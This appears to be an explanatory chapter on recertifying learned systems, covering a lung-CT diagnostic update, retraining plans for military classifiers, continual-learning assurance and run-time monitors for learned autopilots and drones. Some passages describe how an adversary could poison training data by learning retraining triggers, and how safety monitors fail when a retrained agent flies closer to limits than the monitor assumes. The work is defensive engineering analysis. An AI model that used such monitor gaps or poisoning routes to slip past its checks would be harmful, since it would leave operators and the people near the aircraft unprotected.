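*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update to Fibresolve that the manufacturer made under its plan. Fibresolve helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung disease, from CT scans. The first version used only the scan. The second added another network, which also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. Some of the researchers work for the manufacturer.

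They ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease:

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease correctly identified | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) |
| Other patients correctly identified | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) |
| All correct answers | 222 of 300 | 228 of 300 |

The versions disagreed on 10 patients. With only two possible answers, one version must have been right each time. The second version got six more answers right overall, so it must have corrected eight mistakes and introduced two new ones. The test could therefore reveal negative flips, although the difference was too small to show that the second version was better.

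The plan required the new version to be no more than 10 percentage points worse than the old one, allowing for chance. A margin that wide would be dangerous for the fleet's ambulances. If the old classifier recognised all 300 ambulances in a test set, a new one that missed 20 could still pass.

The manufacturer also reused the patients from the study that supported the original authorisation. This made the comparison fair, but it did not show how either version would perform on more recent patients.

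Fibresolve used its first version for the 29 patients whose lung capacity data was missing. A similar fallback would be useful in an aircraft. A classifier that combined camera and radar data could switch to an approved camera-only model if the radar failed.

### Would a plan survive an enemy who adapts?

Unlike diseases, military vehicles can be disguised to fool a particular sensor, as Russian trucks in Ukraine were with zebra stripes. A plan approved in advance can still cover changes that nobody foresaw, because the approval is for a procedure. For example, a plan approved in 2030 could require retraining on recent images of the approved vehicle classes and then passing specified tests. That procedure would apply to striped trucks even if nobody had thought of stripes in 2030. If testing takes one month and a separate approval takes six, the fix would be ready after one month under the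 plan instead of seven.

The tests in the plan would miss the problem if the test images were taken before the stripes appeared, so the protocol would have to require recent images of any new disguise. Until testers had enough of these images, the air force could tell crews not to rely on the labels for striped vehicles.

A plan could also make it easier for an enemy to poison the training data with specially marked vehicles. The FDA expects manufacturers to name what will trigger retraining, such as drift or a certain amount of new data. An enemy that learned the fleet's triggers would know when to show those vehicles to the cameras. The FDA also asks manufacturers how they will prevent malicious additions to their data, but access controls would not stop this attack because the images would be genuine recordings from the air force's own aircraft.

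Secrecy would also remove the safeguard of public scrutiny. The FDA recommends publishing a summary of the planned changes, the tests and the required performance, but an air force could hardly publish the error rates its classifier must meet. Independent reviewers with security clearances would have to check the plan instead.

Some surprises would fall outside any reasonable plan. If an enemy started carrying troops in ambulances, someone would have to decide what the classifier's labels should now mean and how crews may use them. That decision needs legal and military judgement, and the people making it would be under great pressure to decide quickly.

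A plan therefore seems worthwhile for routine retraining, which would probably account for most of the fleet's 120 versions. The air force would also need an emergency procedure for everything else. An emergency approval could expire after, say, 30 days unless the full tests confirmed it.

### A classifier that updates itself

In *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (2023), Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues consider a more ambitious system, which would keep learning in service and help to predict when it needs recertification. They work at a US Naval Air Systems Command centre in Lakehurst, New Jersey, and want cameras on aircraft carriers to track deck activity automatically.

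The design combines several small neural networks. A manager, itself a learned model, gives more weight to the networks that seem most trustworthy for a given image. It bases the weights on factors such as how closely the image resembles each network's training data and how far the top answer leads the next. A separate monitor checks these trust scores against set requirements and can warn the users, start retraining or shut the system down.

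Each network has a fairly stable set of weights and a second set that keeps learning. The second set can replace the first only if it meets the safety and performance standards. The first set must also be failing those standards, unless the operators have chosen to maximise performance and the second set is better. A person must approve the replacement unless the operators have switched that requirement off.

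Goodman and colleagues tested parts of this design on small images of handwritten digits, which they rotated to imitate changing conditions. A network trained on digits rotated by up to 10 degrees made no errors at 10 to 20 degrees, but got only 22 per cent right at 90 to 120 degrees.

They then let the system retrain itself as the digits turned further. When the rotation increased by 10 degrees at each step, retraining made no significant difference. In a second series, which they describe as slower, retraining kept accuracy higher well beyond the original range. They give the steps in this series as 5 to 20 degrees, so it is unclear how much slower it was. They ran each series only three times.

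The incoming images had no labels, so the monitor relied on the trust scores, which tended to fall when accuracy fell. The scores may therefore help detect gradual changes like rotation, but they are less likely to reveal errors that a model makes with confidence. The system could even reinforce such errors, because it adds images it has labeled with confidence to its own training data.

The two components most relevant to recertification are still only ideas, which Goodman and colleagues left for future work to test. A "predictor" would generate images that the system is likely to encounter in future, and a "certifier" would use them to estimate when the system will stop meeting its requirements. An authority could then base an approval's expiry date on evidence. Even a good predictor would struggle if an enemy deliberately did something unlikely.

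### How run-time assurance works

With run-time assurance, engineers accept that they cannot fully verify the learned component and instead limit the harm it can do. Researchers proposed an early version, the simplex architecture, in 1998.

The main aviation standard for it is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), also known as F3269-21. ASTM wrote it with drones in mind but notes that parts may apply to crewed aircraft. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, explain the design, which they helped to draft:

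1. The complex function, such as a learned autopilot, flies the aircraft in normal conditions.
2. An input manager checks the data that the safety system relies on.
3. A safety monitor watches the aircraft, the complex function or both.
4. If either crosses a set threshold, the monitor tells a switch to disconnect the complex function.
5. A simpler recovery function takes over and keeps the aircraft safe.
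6. The monitor may later return control, but engineers must prevent rapid switching back and forth.

The monitor, the switch and the recovery function must meet the assurance level that the complex function would otherwise need. If a failure of the autopilot could destroy the aircraft, engineers have to develop all three to Level A. They can do this because all three can be conventional software with traceable requirements.

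The monitor must also switch early enough for the recovery function to succeed. Suppose that the fleet's aircraft get a learned autopilot, and that they must never descend below 150 metres. The recovery function levels the wings and pulls up. If the aircraft is descending at speed v, the recovery function takes t seconds to respond, and the pull-up provides a net upward acceleration a, the aircraft loses this much height:

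height lost = v × t + v² / (2a)

The monitor must switch before the aircraft's height falls to 150 metres plus this amount. With a response time of half a second, the thresholds are:

| Speed of descent | Threshold if a = 20 m/s² | Threshold if a = 15 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m/s | 238 m | 258 m |
| 100 m/s | 450 m | 533 m |
| 150 m/s | 788 m | 975 m |

Engineers would add a margin for measurement errors. They must also show that a suitable monitor and recovery function exist for every condition in which the autopilot may fly. Where either is missing, they must develop it or prohibit flight in those conditions.

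Run-time assurance could greatly reduce the work of recertification. ASTM states that the 2021 version of its standard allows upgrades to the complex function after certification while minimising further changes to the approval. The air force could retrain the autopilot every quarter and still rely on the existing evidence for the monitor, as long as the retrained autopilot stayed within the conditions the monitor covers.

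The table shows how an update could break that condition. Suppose engineers set a fixed threshold of 450 metres because the old autopilot never descended faster than 100 metres per second. If a retrained version dives at 150, the aircraft needs 788 metres to recover safely, and the monitor will act too late. A monitor that recalculates the threshold from the current speed would avoid this problem.

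The fence can also become outdated even if the autopilot stays the same. Heavier weapons or a worn engine could reduce the available acceleration from 20 to 15 metres per second squared, which raises every threshold. Over thirty years, the air force would have to maintain the monitor's sensors, maps and processor, and recheck the recovery function after major changes to the aircraft.

Finally, the monitor must not depend on the component it checks. If a learned camera model estimated the aircraft's height for both the autopilot and the monitor, one error could affect both.

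### The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System

ASTM uses ground collision avoidance as one of its worked examples. The US Air Force began installing the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on its F-16s in 2014, and later added it to the F-35. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map. When the pilot has almost no time left to avoid the ground, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and then returns control.

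The Air Force has credited the system with saving at least ten F-16 pilots, some of whom had lost consciousness in hard turns. These saves are good evidence that a simple recovery can work in real emergencies. They can't provide a failure rate, because a list of saves leaves out the cases in which the system should have acted but did not.

The F-16 system guards against mistakes by human pilots, not by a learned component. It is still relevant because the same system works for all pilots, even though they differ and nobody can verify them line by line.

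However, a learned agent might trigger the fence much more often than a pilot does. Suppose the recovery fails once in every 10,000 activations. If pilots in the hypothetical fleet trigger it once every 10,000 flight hours, the fleet's 60,000 hours a year produce six activations, and the air force should expect one failure in about 1,700 years. If an agent learns to fly close to the limits and triggers it once every flight hour, the air force should expect six failures a year. Testers should therefore count activations for each new version, even if every recovery succeeds.

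### Learned agents on the X-62A

The fastest publicly known changes to learned flight software took place on the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses for research. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and the Air Force Test Pilot School tested learned agents on it between December 2022 and September 2023. In April 2024, DARPA announced that the teams had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights.

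The flights led up to practice dogfights between the X-62A and an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the agent off, but DARPA reported that they never had to during the dogfights. It did not announce who won.

The X-62A flights show that a team can update learned flight software quickly when the aircraft has strong safeguards. With only 21 flights, they are weak evidence about how often those safeguards would be needed. Even if no flight had required an intervention, the true rate could be as high as 13 per cent of flights, at 95 per cent confidence. An operational drone would have no safety pilot aboard, so its automatic recovery would have to handle every such case.

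### Separate software in Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The US Air Force is developing uncrewed jets, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, to fly alongside its fighters. Two prototypes, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, first flew in August and October 2025.

The Air Force wants to keep the mission software, which plans and carries out tactics, separate from the software that keeps the aircraft flying. It owns a reference architecture that defines how the two exchange information. One company can therefore supply the aircraft and another the mission software, and the Air Force can replace the mission software without buying a new aircraft.

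This separation could also limit how much has to be recertified. If the mission software requests a turn that would overstress the wings, the flight software can reject it. Engineers could then update the tactics without reviewing most of the flight-control evidence again. They would still have to test the connection between the two systems. For example, a new version of the mission software might send requests faster than the flight software can handle them.

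Separating the software helps much less with the evidence about weapons, because mission software that never endangers the aircraft could still direct it towards the wrong target.

### Why a fence cannot recognise a target

A monitor needs a rule it can check without trusting the learned component. *Run-time assurance* works for limits on height, speed and position because engineers can write down what counts as safe and measure it directly. Zheng and colleagues likewise restrict independent checks to cases where engineers can formally specify what is correct.

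No simple rule defines a missile launcher in a camera image, which is why engineers need a learned classifier. They could use a second learned model as the monitor, but they would have to test that model too, and it might make the same mistakes if its developers trained it on similar images.

Simple rules can still catch some errors. A monitor could reject any "missile launcher" shorter than 8 metres. This would protect most cars and vans, but not a 12-metre bus, which is about as long as many launchers.

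A geographical fence can reduce the number of mistakes without making the classifier more accurate. Suppose an armed drone would encounter 5,000 buses a year and mistake one in 1,000 for a launcher, an average of five mistakes a year. If a monitor confines its attacks to an area where it encounters only 200 buses a year, the average falls to 0.2 mistakes a year. Each bus inside the area still faces the same risk, and retraining could raise that risk without triggering the monitor.

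Target recognition often has a safe backup, since a drone can hold its fire or refer the decision to a person when its identification is uncertain. But it lacks a reliable monitor to decide when to use that backup. A battery defending a base against missiles may lack both, because holding fire against a real missile leaves the people on the base unprotected.
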